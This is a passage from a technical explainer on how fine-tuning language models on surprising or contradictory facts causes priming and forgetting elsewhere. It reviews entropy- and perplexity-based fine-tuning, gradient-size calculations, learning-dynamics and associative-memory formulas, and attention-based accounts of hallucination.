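loss = −Σ [ H(t) / ln 20 ] × log p(correct token at t)

H(t) is the entropy over the 20 most likely tokens at position t. Dividing it by ln 20, about 3.0, keeps the weight between 0 and 1, and the weight is 1 when all 20 tokens are equally likely. In the four-color example, the entropy is 0.39, so the weight is 0.13 and the push toward "vermilion" shrinks to about an eighth of its normal size.

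The table shows the effect on general ability. Each score is the average of three tests, which cover general knowledge, following instructions and working out what Chinese pronouns refer to.

| Model | Training material | Before | After ordinary fine-tuning | After entropy-adaptive fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Mathematics | 81.1 | 76.5 | 80.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Mathematics | 84.8 | 81.6 | 83.7 |
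| GLM4-9B | Mathematics | 76.6 | 70.6 | 72.7 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Medicine | 86.1 | 81.3 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | Using software tools | 81.1 | 74.8 | 77.5 |

The method avoided between a third and three quarters of the loss, and the models' scores on the subject they were trained on stayed within one point of those from ordinary fine-tuning. The losses varied by test and by model. When the smallest model trained on mathematics, its score on Chinese pronouns fell by 10.7 points and its general knowledge score fell by 0.6. In the 32-billion-weight model, the general knowledge score fell by 7.2 points and the pronoun score rose.

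DFT, one of the rival methods that Diao and colleagues tested, helps show whether confidence matters in addition to probability. It multiplies each token's loss by the token's probability, so it weakens the effect of all improbable tokens, whether or not the model was confident in something else. On mathematics, DFT gave a better general score than ordinary fine-tuning for the smallest model (78.1 against 76.5), but a worse one for the 32-billion-weight model (80.7 against 81.6) and for GLM4-9B (68.2 against 70.6). The entropy-based method did better in all three cases.

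This somewhat supports the idea that confident conflicts do more harm than other improbable tokens. It isn't conclusive, because the two methods differ in other ways, and the models also learned less mathematics with DFT. A cleaner control would leave out the same number of equally improbable tokens from high-entropy positions.

Entropy-adaptive fine-tuning wouldn't help much with an injected fact. Diao and colleagues point out that it would hinder anyone trying to teach a model that "the sky is green", because it treats the new fact as a conflict and suppresses it. It would also suppress the claim about joy and vermilion if the model was already sure of another color.

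### Are the gradients really larger?

Diao and colleagues argue that a confident conflict does damage because it causes "a very large gradient". The gradient is much larger than for a word the model expected, but the difference is much smaller when the comparison is with an equally improbable word to which the model had no strong alternative.

The error signal at the model's output has an entry for every token, and its overall size follows from adding up their squares:

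size² = (1 − p(correct))² + Σ p(other)²

If the correct token has a probability close to zero, the first term is close to 1. The second term is nearly 0 if the model spreads the remaining probability over thousands of tokens, and nearly 1 if it puts almost all of it on one token. The total size therefore lies between 1 and √2 (about 1.4).

| Situation | Probability of the correct token | Other tokens | Size of the error |
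|---|---|---|---|
| Most extreme confident conflict | about 0 | One token at about 1 | 1.41 |
| Four-color model | 0.001 | "Yellow" at 0.902 | 1.35 |
| Thousand-color model | 0.001 | 999 colors at 0.001 each | 1.00 |
| Expected word | 0.95 | One token at 0.05 | 0.07 |

At the output, a confident conflict produces an error at most about 1.4 times as large as that of an uncertain miss. The same limit applies to the gradient of the readout matrix if the hidden representations have similar lengths. It may not hold in earlier layers, because the error can grow or shrink as it passes back through the network. Diao and colleagues also mapped gradient sizes for real tokens, and they describe the gradient pressure as strongest on low-probability tokens, which fits this calculation.

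If confident conflicts are especially harmful, the direction of the push may matter more than its size. When the model is confident in an established answer that conflicts with the new fact, nearly all of the downward push falls on that answer, whereas when the model is uncertain, the push is spread over so many answers that none loses much.

A similar calculation shows that the strength of the first upward push on the keyword cannot explain why more surprising keywords spread further. The push is 1 minus the keyword's probability, so it is 0.999 for a keyword with probability 0.001 and 0.99999 for one with probability 0.00001. Below the threshold, the first push is practically the same for every text. The difference in priming must come from something else, such as how many steps the push lasts or how the change travels through the network.

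### Leaving out improbable tokens

Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, considered probability but not confidence. They fine-tuned models on MBPP, a set of short Python programming problems, and tested them on mathematics, science questions and database queries. Before training, they calculated each token's perplexity, which is 1 divided by its probability. They then left tokens above a certain perplexity out of the loss.

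The table gives the results for Gemma 2 2B, a model with about two billion weights. The last column is the average change in scores on the other tasks, relative to those before training.

| Tokens left out of the loss | Share of all tokens (percent) | Change on other tasks (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −38.2 |
| Perplexity above 1,000 | 6.3 | −2.9 |
| Perplexity above 25 | 12.3 | −2.5 |
| Perplexity above 10 | 15.1 | −0.7 |
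| Perplexity above 2.5 | 23.8 | +0.4 |
| Perplexity above 1.5 | 26.1 | −0.3 |
| Random tokens | 25 | −8.6 |
| Tokens with the lowest perplexity | 25 | −7.9 |

A perplexity of 1,000 is a probability of 0.001, the level at which Sun and colleagues saw priming begin. Wu and colleagues removed most of the damage by leaving out only the tokens above that perplexity, about one in sixteen. The match may well be a coincidence, because they tried only a handful of cutoffs and measured something different. At one in sixteen, such improbable tokens are also fairly common in ordinary training material, so an Outlandish keyword isn't unusual in this respect.

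The two bottom rows make the result less impressive. Leaving out random tokens reduced the loss from 38.2 to 8.6 percent, even though most of the improbable tokens remained in training. So most of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning didn't require choosing the surprising tokens. The ordinary run also seems to have been unusually destructive, since it made the model more than 20 percent worse at programming, the task it was training on.

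Part of the loss came from the learning rate. When Wu and colleagues lowered it from 0.00002 to 0.0000001, Gemma lost 4.7 percent on the other tasks after ordinary fine-tuning, instead of 38.2 percent. When they also left out tokens with a perplexity above 2.5, it gained 0.5 percent. Llama 3 8B similarly lost 34.7 percent at the higher rate and 1.6 percent at the lower one. In the table's more reliable comparison, leaving out the most improbable tokens still led to a smaller loss (2.9 percent) than leaving out random ones (8.6 percent), with a quarter as many tokens removed.

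Wu and colleagues also checked whether the method works only because the weights change less. In Llama 3 8B, the size of the total weight change was 17.75 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.55 when they left out the improbable tokens. They then kept every token and got changes about as small with dropout and weight decay, two standard ways of restraining training, but the model still lost between 3.5 and 11.2 percent on other tasks. With a penalty for departing from the original model's predictions, the loss was only 0.2 percent. The size of the weight change therefore seems to explain some of the damage, but not all of it.

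High perplexity can reflect either a confident conflict or plain uncertainty, so this study can't show which causes the harm. The method has the same drawback for single facts as the one from Diao and colleagues, because the surprising word is the fact to be learned. A model that never trains on "vermilion" won't learn what color goes with joy.

### Contradicting what the model has learned

Clemente, Ben Houidi and colleagues (2025), in *In Praise of Stubbornness*, compared the effects of training a model on new facts and on contradictory ones. They first taught the 2019 model GPT-2 small a set of 2,000 facts. After they added 1,000 new facts that didn't conflict with the old ones, the model still got about 93 percent of the old facts right. They then trained it on 1,000 statements that contradicted those new facts. Accuracy on the original 2,000 facts fell to 18 percent, even though they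 were unrelated to the contradictory statements.

Fewer contradictions were just as harmful under ordinary fine-tuning. Accuracy on the old facts was 24 percent after 100 contradictory facts and 11 percent after 10. Contradictions also did far more damage than new facts in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, which has six billion weights.

A new fact and a contradictory one can both be improbable before training. The main difference is that the model already has a firm answer for the contradictory fact to conflict with, because the researchers had taught it one. The result fits well with the idea that surprise is harmful when the new fact conflicts with something the model is confident about. However, Clemente and colleagues didn't relate the damage to token probabilities, so the contradictory answers may simply have been more improbable than the new ones.

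With ordinary fine-tuning, the model also needed twice as many passes to learn the contradictory facts, and the extra passes could have caused some of the damage. Clemente and colleagues partly addressed this by using the same settings for both kinds of fact with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. The models learned the contradictory facts less well and still lost much of their old knowledge, so extra training can't be the whole explanation.

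The figure for 10 facts needs more caution because Clemente and colleagues tried such small sets only with contradictory facts. It isn't clear how much damage 10 non-contradictory facts would have done under the same training. The learning rate for GPT-2 small was also high, at 0.0005, ten times the rate in the Outlandish experiments. Training a small model on 10 sentences at that rate until it has learned them perfectly might damage it whatever the sentences contain.

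Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between a model that gave the newly taught answers to the old questions, which would be a form of priming, and one that forgot the old answers. The keyword-probability result is only about priming.

Clemente and colleagues also tested whether simple classifiers could recognize a contradiction before the model trained on it, using a mix of familiar, new and contradictory facts in roughly equal numbers. A classifier that used the probabilities the model assigned to the tokens of each answer was right 85 percent of the time. Adding information about the model's other predictions at the same positions raised accuracy to 98 percent. This suggests that the whole distribution contains useful information beyond the probability of the correct word.

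The task may have been easier than it sounds, because a classifier could have learned to spot invented names rather than missing knowledge. A language model wrote the new facts, and some were plainly fanciful, such as one about reaching the "Floating Academia of Zephyria" through the "Cloud Realms".

No one seems to have tested whether, for a single injected fact, confidence and keyword probability together predict priming better than keyword probability alone. Sun and colleagues already measured both entropy and keyword probability for all 1,320 Outlandish texts, so researchers could compare texts with the same keyword and keyword probability but different entropy. If priming depends on how confidently the model expected a different word, the lower-entropy texts should cause more of it.

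## How an update for one fact changes predictions elsewhere

The strength of the first upward push on a keyword can't explain why more surprising keywords spread further. We can look for an explanation by working out how a single gradient step on the joy text changes the prediction after "The color of sand typically is", and then adding up the effects of many such steps.

### One gradient step, seen from another context

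When the weights move a little, the change in any prediction is roughly the gradient of that prediction times the change in the weights. Training on the joy text moves the weights by η times the gradient of log p(vermilion | joy). For sand, this gives:

change in log p(vermilion | sand) ≈ η × [gradient of log p(vermilion | sand)] · [gradient of log p(vermilion | joy)]

The dot means we multiply the two gradients weight by weight and add up the products. A weight adds to the spillover if raising it makes "vermilion" more likely in both contexts, and subtracts from it if raising it makes the word more likely in one context and less likely in the other. If the two predictions depended on entirely separate weights, the sum would be zero.

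Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split this product into three factors:

change in log p(· | other context) ≈ −η × A × K × G

- G is the output error on the trained example, meaning the predicted distribution minus the correct token. It is the error signal from the first section with the sign reversed, which is why the formula has a minus sign.
- K is the similarity of the two contexts as the network sees them. It is a large table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. Each entry gives how far a push on one token's logit in the trained context moves some token's logit in the other context. Its technical name is the empirical neural tangent kernel.
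- A reflects the current state of the prediction being changed. It converts the logit changes into changes in log probability by subtracting their average, weighted by the current probabilities. This is necessary because softmax gives the same output when all logits rise by the same amount.

The split follows from the chain rule. The weights affect the prediction about sand only through the logits for sand, and the training loss only through the logits for joy. K combines the gradients of these two sets of logits with respect to the weights. A is the derivative of the prediction with respect to the sand logits, and G is the derivative of the loss with respect to the joy logits.

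To see how the factors work together in the invented four-color model, suppose each color's logit for sand moves by a tenth of the push the joy text gives that color.

| Next token | Probability for sand before (percent) | Push from the joy text | Logit change for sand | After subtracting the average | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yellow | 70 | −0.902 | −0.090 | −0.025 | −2.5% |
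| gold | 29 | −0.067 | −0.007 | +0.058 | +6% |
| red | 0.99 | −0.030 | −0.003 | +0.062 | +6% |
| vermilion | 0.01 | +0.999 | +0.100 | +0.165 | +18% |

The weighted average of the logit changes is −0.065. "Vermilion" becomes 18 percent more likely, more than its own logit change would produce, because the joy text also lowered the logit of "yellow", the main answer for sand. "Gold" and "red" also become more likely, although the training text slightly lowered their logits.

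The relative change in a word's probability also depends on how probable the word was before the update. If an update raises the keyword's logit by 0.1 and leaves the other logits unchanged, a keyword with a tiny probability becomes about 10 percent likelier, while one with a probability of 0.9 becomes only about 1 percent likelier because its probability is already close to 1.

In the table, a push on one color affects only the same color in the other context. The readout matrix behaves this way if the hidden representations stay fixed, because its contribution to K is a single number, the dot product of the two contexts' hidden representations. The backbone also contributes to K, and through it a push on "vermilion" can also move "scarlet".

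Ren and Sutherland demonstrate the idea with a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A training step on an image of a 4 made the answer "4" more likely for other images of a 4. It also made "4" more likely for images of a 9, which look similar, and had almost no effect on images of a 0. The effect on images of a 9 closely resembles priming, because the trained answer becomes more likely for an input where it is wrong.

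### From one token to a whole text

Each token in a training text has its own error, so Ren and Sutherland multiply the three factors at each position and add up the results. Every word of the hurricane story, including those before the keyword, contributes to the change in the prediction of "vermilion" for sand. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a study of models that refuse harmless requests, simplifies the problem by applying the formula only to the first token of the answer. That simplification wouldn't work for the Outlandish texts, because their keyword comes last.

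Ren and Sutherland also fine-tuned language models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families, with up to 2.8 billion weights. They trained on 5,000 questions with answers, so this is evidence about training on many examples. At regular intervals, they measured the probability the model assigned to various responses to a given question.

The model became steadily more likely to answer one training question with the response to another. Responses from the test set, which the model had not trained on, became slightly more likely at first and then less likely, so the lasting increase was specific to the trained responses. Ren and Sutherland suggest that this increase explains some of the hallucinations that appear after fine-tuning.

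They also shuffled the words of the correct response and found that the shuffled version became less likely throughout training. This counts against the simplest account of spillover, in which training makes every trained word more likely everywhere. But the probability of a whole response is the product of its words' probabilities, so it can fall even if a few of those words become more likely in some places.

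The three-factor formula holds for small steps of plain gradient descent. Over a long run of training, K changes too. Ren and Sutherland require only that the relative influence of one example on other contexts stays fairly stable. In the digit network, they could calculate K directly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* describes the first 30 or so of 1,000 passes through the data as messy. After that, the size of K still changed a lot, but the ranking of the digits stayed relatively stable. Calculating K for a language model takes too much computation, so they tracked a lower bound on its size, which was also relatively stable.

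The formula fits the Outlandish experiments less exactly, because Sun and colleagues trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each weight. On its first step, Adam moves nearly every weight by about the learning rate, whatever the gradient's size, so doubling the error would leave that step almost unchanged. The seven other examples in the batch also affect the rescaling. The three factors are still useful for reasoning about which contexts an update reaches, but not for calculating a priming score.

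### Facts as entries in an associative memory

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, derive a simpler formula for facts that link a subject to an answer. They treat the model's stored facts as an associative memory, a matrix W that turns a representation of the subject into a prediction of the answer. The key k(x) is the model's internal representation of subject x, and each possible answer y has an output direction u(y). The logit of an answer is:

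s(y | x) = u(y) · W k(x)

Now suppose that the model takes one gradient step on a new fact with subject j and answer a. For another subject h, the logits change by:

change in s(y | h) = η × [u(y) · (u(a) − ū)] × [k(j) · k(h)]

Here ū is the average output direction, weighted by the probabilities the model gave to the possible answers for j. The first bracket is the answer term, which sets how strongly the step pushes each answer. The second is the key overlap, which sets how much of that push reaches subject h. If all keys have length 1, the overlap is the cosine of the angle between the two keys, so it is 1 for identical keys and 0 for keys at right angles.

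In the paper's example, the model learns that an invented town named Bergadena is in Greece. The update also pushes the model's answer for Milan toward Greece, in proportion to the overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan. If the town were named Loc_fcfb46ee, the push toward Greece would be equally strong, but it would affect the answer for Milan much less.

The answer term corresponds to the output error, and the key overlap corresponds to the similarity between contexts. The current prediction matters only afterwards, when softmax turns the new logits into probabilities. Unlike the four-color table, the answer term also covers related words. If the output directions of "scarlet" and "vermilion" are close together, a step that raises the logit of one also raises that of the other, an effect the priming score would not measure.

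The answer term in the formula is the same for every subject, so it cancels when we divide another subject's logit change by the trained subject's. If the keys have length 1, the other subject's logit change is therefore the key overlap times the trained subject's change. With an overlap of 0.4, each logit changes 40 percent as much for the other subject as for the trained one, at every step, as long as the keys don't change.

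Before any fine-tuning, Kaplan and colleagues measured key overlaps in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion weights. The average overlap with real cities was 0.45 for random identifiers and 0.71 for invented names made from pieces of real ones. Kaplan and colleagues use the overlaps only to predict which facts the model will forget more than others. The overlaps are not literal leak rates, since training on the identifiers caused hardly any forgetting despite their overlap of 0.45.

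### What the memory formula leaves out

Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge that their formula is idealized. It is accurate only to first order in the learning rate, so it ignores how the steps interact. It also treats the memory as a single matrix with a linear readout, whereas a real model spreads its facts over many layers. They show that the formula extends to several components, each with its own key overlap, without changing the prediction that more overlap causes more interference.

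The formula also treats the keys as fixed during training, but measurements from the same work show that they move. After fine-tuning on 10,000 facts about name-like places, the internal representations of other places had shifted by about 11 percent, measured as 1 minus the cosine. About 5 percentage points of this came from learning the question format, since a similar shift appeared with the random identifiers. An overlap measured before training may therefore be somewhat wrong by the end.

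Kaplan and colleagues make further assumptions when they analyze many new facts at once. They assume that no two new facts have the same answer, and that none shares its answer with the old fact under study. They also assume that no single answer starts with much total probability across the new subjects, and that the output directions are random and unrelated to one another. They acknowledge that their experiments violate the assumptions about distinct answers, because the same countries recur.

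A single injected fact meets most of these conditions because there are no other new facts for it to clash with. The assumption that output directions are random still matters, but it fits poorly for words as closely related as color names.

Their analysis also suggests a reason why one fact and many facts might do different kinds of damage. A new fact pulls other subjects toward its own answer, with a strength of:

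η × (1 − p) × key overlap

Here p is the probability the model currently gives the new answer for its own subject. The step also disturbs the other answers at random, because the output directions are not perfectly perpendicular. For one fact and output directions with 1,000 dimensions, the paper's bound limits the typical disturbance to about 6 percent of η times the overlap. While the new answer is still improbable, the pull toward it is many times stronger than this disturbance, so we expect one injected fact to cause mainly priming. With many thousands of facts, the random disturbances add up and can displace an old answer.

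### Why a surprising keyword could leak more

The strength of each update depends on 1 − p, where p is the probability the model assigns to the keyword, so the updates weaken only as the model learns the fact. A surprising keyword starts with a lower p and takes more steps to learn, which gives spillover into other predictions more time to build up.

This distance is easiest to measure in log-odds, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), because changes to a word's logit add directly to its log-odds, provided the other words' logits stay in the same proportion. When a probability is very small, adding *x* to its log-odds multiplies it by about *eˣ*.

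The following table uses assumed numbers for illustration. Training raises the keyword's probability to 0.5 in the text it was learned from, and a fixed share of the gain in log-odds carries over to a context where the keyword is very improbable.

| Keyword probability before training | Gain in log-odds on the way to 0.5 | Factor elsewhere if 40 percent leaks | Factor elsewhere if 10 percent leaks |
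|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| 0.01 | 4.6 | 6.3 | 1.6 |
| 0.001 | 6.9 | 16 | 2.0 |
| 0.0001 | 9.2 | 40 | 2.5 |
| 0.00001 | 11.5 | 100 | 3.2 |

With a 40 percent leak, the keyword that started at a probability of 0.00001 becomes a hundred times more likely elsewhere, and the one that started at 0.1 becomes 2.4 times more likely. The same leak produces very different priming scores because learning had to raise the two keywords' probabilities by very different factors.

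The first step can't account for this, because the upward push is similar for both keywords, at 0.99999 for one and 0.9 for the other. Suppose each step raises the keyword's log-odds by the size of this push. With a 40 percent leak, one step then multiplies the keyword's probability elsewhere by 1.49 in the first case and 1.43 in the second.

The gap grows over the following steps. The keyword that started at a probability of 0.1 passes 0.5 after 3 steps, while the one that started at 0.00001 takes 13. For most of those 13 steps the keyword is still improbable, so each update stays close to full strength and spills over to other predictions about as much as the first one did.

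Sun and colleagues trained on every text for the same number of steps in a given setting, rather than stopping at a particular probability. Using a fixed number of steps makes the difference a little smaller but doesn't remove it. After 20 steps of the same size, the two keywords reach probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.94 in their own texts, and the factors elsewhere are about 220 and 7.

So accumulation can, in principle, explain why surprise predicts priming. It doesn't explain the threshold near a starting probability of 0.001, above which the Outlandish texts caused very little priming. In the table, a keyword that starts at 0.001 becomes 16 times more likely elsewhere, and one that starts at 0.01 becomes six times more likely. Each tenfold drop in the starting probability multiplies this factor by about 2.5, both above and below 0.001, so accumulation predicts a smooth curve with no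 threshold.

A smaller leak doesn't produce a threshold either. At 10 percent, the factors for keywords with probabilities above 0.001 are small enough to count as "very little priming", but the factor for the most surprising keyword is still only 3.2. A real bend in the curve would require the leaked share to grow with surprise. That could happen if strange texts changed the weights less specifically than ordinary ones, but this is a guess. The curve may also be smooth, with small increases that are hard to tell from noise.

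The account also doesn't easily explain the most striking cases, in which the keyword replaced an answer that the model had given a high probability. Suppose the model gives "gray" a probability of 0.9 for sand and "vermilion" 0.00001. A hundredfold increase would raise the probability of "vermilion" to only 0.001. To match "gray", it would have to gain about 11.4 in log-odds, nearly as much as it gained in its own text when its probability there rose to 0.5. Either the leak was close to complete, or "vermilion" started from a much higher probability, or training continued well past the point where the model had learned the text.

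### Does priming follow memorization?

Sun and colleagues considered a similar explanation. A model has to raise the keyword's probability much further to memorize a surprising text than an unsurprising one, for instance to nearly 1 from 0.00001 rather than from 0.1. If this increase in the text's own context causes the change in other contexts, priming should grow along with memorization.

Sun and colleagues tested whether memorization and priming increase together by comparing, for each text, the change in the logarithm of the memorization score with the change in the logarithm of the priming score over the first five gradient steps. In PaLM 2, texts with larger gains in memorization also showed larger gains in priming, but this was not the case in Llama or Gemma. The researchers conclude that the models "learn to prime differently" and write that the mechanism "still eludes us".

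The simple version of the account, in which the same share of every text's gain spills over to other predictions, can't fully explain priming. Surprise predicted priming in all three model families, but the link proposed to explain this was absent in Llama and Gemma.

But five steps may be too few for a fair test. In the illustration above, a keyword that starts at 0.00001 gains 5.0 in log-odds over the first five steps, and one that starts at 0.001 gains 4.9. Their memorization scores have grown by similar factors, so there is hardly any difference that priming could reflect. The gap appears later, when the less surprising keyword is nearly learned and the other is still far from learned. If PaLM 2 learned the texts in fewer steps than Llama and Gemma, its memorization scores would already differ between texts after five steps, and the coupling would be visible only in PaLM 2.

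Sun and colleagues used the same learning rate for all the models. The same rate can change one model's predictions much more than another's, depending on how many weights each model has and how sensitive its predictions are to them. The models therefore plausibly learned at different speeds, but this is a conjecture, as are the other possible differences discussed below.

One possibility is that the similarity between contexts varies more from text to text in Llama and Gemma. If one vermilion text has a key overlap of 0.1 with the prefixes about color and another has 0.6, the second could cause more priming even if the model memorized it less. Differences in overlap would then hide the effect of memorization, although surprise might still predict priming if the more surprising texts gained enough by the end of training.

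The rest of the text could also affect priming more in some models than in others. The memorization score covers only the keyword, but the update depends on the errors at every position. In a text about a singing kumquat that ends with "ramen", many words before the keyword are surprising too, and their gradients might change the model's predictions about food before it has made much progress on the keyword. If these contributions are large in a model, its priming would be only weakly related to its memorization of the keyword.

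The models also divide words into tokens differently. If "vermilion" is one token in one model and several in another, a score based on the first token would measure something slightly different in each. A token like "ver" can begin many other words, so its probability may rise or fall for reasons unrelated to the color.

The differences can't be entirely due to architecture. Sun and colleagues ran the same test on FLAN, an instruction-tuned model with the same architecture as PaLM 2, and found a significantly different correlation between memorization and priming. The extra training must therefore have changed how the two relate. It could have changed the similarity between contexts or the model's confidence in its existing answers, but the test doesn't distinguish between these.

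Extending the comparison from five steps to the full 20 or 40 would show whether the missing coupling appears later. Measuring memorization in log-odds would also help, because the memorization score has a ceiling. The score barely changes once the model has nearly learned the text, even while the log-odds are still rising and affecting predictions in other contexts.

A more direct test would measure the similarity between contexts. The full table K is too large to calculate for a language model, but researchers don't need it to study one keyword. The dot product at the start of this section requires only two gradients, one for the keyword in its own text and one for the keyword after a thematic prefix, and each takes a single backward pass. Researchers could calculate this product for all 1,320 Outlandish texts before training and at several points during it. If the sum of the products over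 the training steps matched the observed priming in Llama and Gemma as well as in PaLM 2, that would support the accumulation account. If it didn't, the difference would have to come from the other words in the text, the rest of the batch or Adam's rescaling.

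## Which other contexts are affected

A single injected fact spreads mainly to contexts that share its theme. Sun and colleagues found this when they tested color words after sentence openings about countries and jobs. Most of the more detailed evidence comes from experiments that train models on many facts, from thirty in one to a million in another. These experiments also usually measure how many old facts a model still gets right, rather than priming. Their results can be a good guide to which contexts a single fact would affect, but a poor guide to how much it would change them.

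### New facts about familiar-looking names

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the damage depends on what the new facts are about. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the countries of invented places and checked how many real facts it lost, counting only facts it had reliably known beforehand. In one version the places had names like Bergadena, built from pieces of real place names, and in the other they had random identifiers such as Loc_fcfb46ee. Both versions used the same question, countries and training procedure, and the model learned all the new facts in both.

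After the model learned a million new facts with invented names, its accuracy on the facts it had known fell by 39 percentage points. With identifiers, it fell by between 0 and 4 points at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. A lack of capacity would not explain this difference, because a million identifiers should have displaced about as many old facts as a million names. Neither would a habit of guessing learned from unfamiliar facts, since training on the identifiers should have produced it too.

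Kaplan and colleagues then made two intermediate kinds of name by replacing one or two tokens of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind and compared the damage with how much the names' keys overlapped with those of real cities before training (the similarity in the table). They also trained a probe, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal representations, to tell real cities from things that aren't places.

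| Kind of name | Similarity to real cities | Probability of "city" according to the probe | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 0.29 | 2.1 |
| Invented name, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 0.50 | 3.8 |
| Invented name, one token replaced | 0.64 | 0.62 | 7.2 |
| Invented name | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The damage increases with similarity, but not in proportion. It grows fivefold while similarity grows by a little over half. This is consistent with the associative-memory formula, in which the push on an old fact depends on key overlap. A model loses an old answer only when the push exceeds that answer's lead over its nearest competitor, so a slightly stronger push can make the model lose many old answers.

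Answers with a small lead should be the first to change, and another of their experiments fits this. They trained models on a mix of real facts, half of them unknown to the model. Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy fell from about 64 to 43 percent on facts it had previously got right with some prompts but not others, and by about 13 points on firmly known facts. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B showed the same pattern, losing 18 to 19 points on the less firmly known facts and 11 to 12 on the firmly known ones.

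The kind of answer made little difference. When Kaplan and colleagues replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels, the model still lost 38 to 41 points after learning a million facts about name-like places. With identifiers as places, it lost 4 points whatever the answers were. These results don't necessarily contradict the finding that a keyword's surprise predicts priming, even though a random label is far more surprising than "Greece". The labels presumably recurred across many facts, so they would soon have become less surprising. Kaplan and colleagues also counted lost answers, not how often the new ones appeared in their place.

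The ordering in the table should also hold for a single fact, because the similarities exist before any training and the formula applies to each gradient step separately. The losses should be smaller, because even 10,000 facts about name-like places caused a loss of only 10 points. One fact would probably change only answers that were already close to a tie, while making its own keyword somewhat more likely in many contexts. Unfortunately, most facts anyone would want to add to a model are about people, companies and places with ordinary names.

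### Facts of the same type, and of other types

Kaplan and colleagues used only one kind of question in these experiments with invented places. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied how the damage spreads from one kind of fact to another. Their dataset, Biography-Reasoning, has 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a major and a university. They first taught a model the facts about 2,000 of these people through continued pretraining, then fine-tuned it on questions about half of those people and tested it on the other half. In the comparison runs, all the fine-tuning questions of one type, such as birth years, were about the 1,000 people the model had never seen.

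The table gives the resulting loss of accuracy in percent, relative to a model fine-tuned only on known facts. The real-world questions came from Wikidata and did not concern the invented people. For the last row, Dang and colleagues replaced the invented biographies with real facts.

| Model | Same type of fact | Other types in the dataset | Real-world questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 54 | 3 | 18 |
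| Llama-3.2-1B | 50 | 1 | 11 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 81 | 2 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 74 | 3 | 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, real facts | 37 | 3 | 7 |

After learning new birth years, a model got at most about half as many of the old birth years right as before. The damage did not shrink in the larger models. Accuracy fell more on unrelated real-world questions than on questions about the majors and universities of the same invented people, which is a little odd. Dang and colleagues attribute this to known facts of the other three types, which were still in the training data and protected the model. The real-world column is therefore the better guide to what happens without that protection. The losses there are small in absolute terms, though. Qwen2.5-1.5B initially answered only about 20 percent of the real-world questions correctly and lost between 2 and 6 percentage points.

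Unknown facts did more harm when every fact of their type was unknown. Dang and colleagues replaced between 5 and 100 percent of the facts of one type with unknown facts, and either kept or removed the remaining known ones. When they kept the known facts, accuracy fell slowly at first and then sharply once the unknown facts dominated. When they removed the known facts, accuracy fell steeply even at low percentages. They don't report a run with equally few known facts, so part of that drop may have come from having fewer training examples of the question.

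This matters for a single fact because an injected fact is usually the only one of its type in the training data. The claim about joy and vermilion was mixed in with Wikipedia or Alpaca texts, which rarely give the color of a feeling. This setup therefore resembles the harsher condition, in which the new material appears without familiar material of the same type.

The number of updates also mattered. Dang and colleagues taught the model new facts through continued pretraining, and new birth years lowered accuracy on old ones from 66 to 56 percent. When the researchers cut the batch size from 16 to 1, so that the model took many more steps on the same data, accuracy fell from 42 to 2 percent. Small batches also make each step noisier, but more data and shorter text segments, which also added steps, had similar effects. The Outlandish experiments train on an injected fact for only a few dozen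 steps, so the losses in the table are probably far larger than one fact would cause.

### Less attention to the name

Dang and colleagues propose a mechanism based on attention, the part of the network that determines how strongly each earlier token influences the next prediction. They measured the model's attention to the person's name as it began its answer. As the share of unknown facts in training rose, attention to the name declined and errors increased.

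If a model mostly ignores "Darreus Hsiao" in "What major did Darreus Hsiao study?", it must rely on the rest of the question, which is the same for everyone. It can still infer that the answer is a major, but it has little information about which one. Training on known facts had the opposite effect and strengthened attention to names, so the researchers also tried adding known facts late in training.

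To test whether the changes in attention cause the errors or are only correlated with them, Dang and colleagues added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. The model then lost much less accuracy on questions of the same type and on real-world questions, so changes in attention probably cause some of the damage. But on the real-world questions, attention to the names fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy held up better, so the amount of attention to the names can't fully explain the errors.

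One repeated fact may encourage this shortcut more than many different facts do. To learn which of a thousand people studied dentistry, a model has to use their names, because the wording alone doesn't distinguish them. In the text about joy, "vermilion" follows "the color" every time, so training on it doesn't penalize a model for ignoring "joy". A model that learned the fact this way would also tend to produce "vermilion" after "The color of sand typically is". This is an inference from the mechanism, and measuring attention to "joy" before and after training would be a simple check.

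### Shared wording and shared meaning

Dang and colleagues also wrote questions that required some reasoning, such as "Is the number of Darreus Hsiao's birth year an odd number?" They trained a model on one such question with unknown people and tested it on variants. One variant asked about an even number instead, which changed the meaning but hardly changed the wording. Another reworded the question without changing its meaning, asking whether the year, "when considered as an integer", belonged "under the category of odd values". The table averages the results over twelve kinds of question.

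| Test question compared with the trained one | Shared tokens (percent) | Drop in performance (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100 | 25.6 |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97 | 18.8 |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89 | 16.6 |
| Different wording, same meaning | 62 | 6.7 |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52 | 5.9 |

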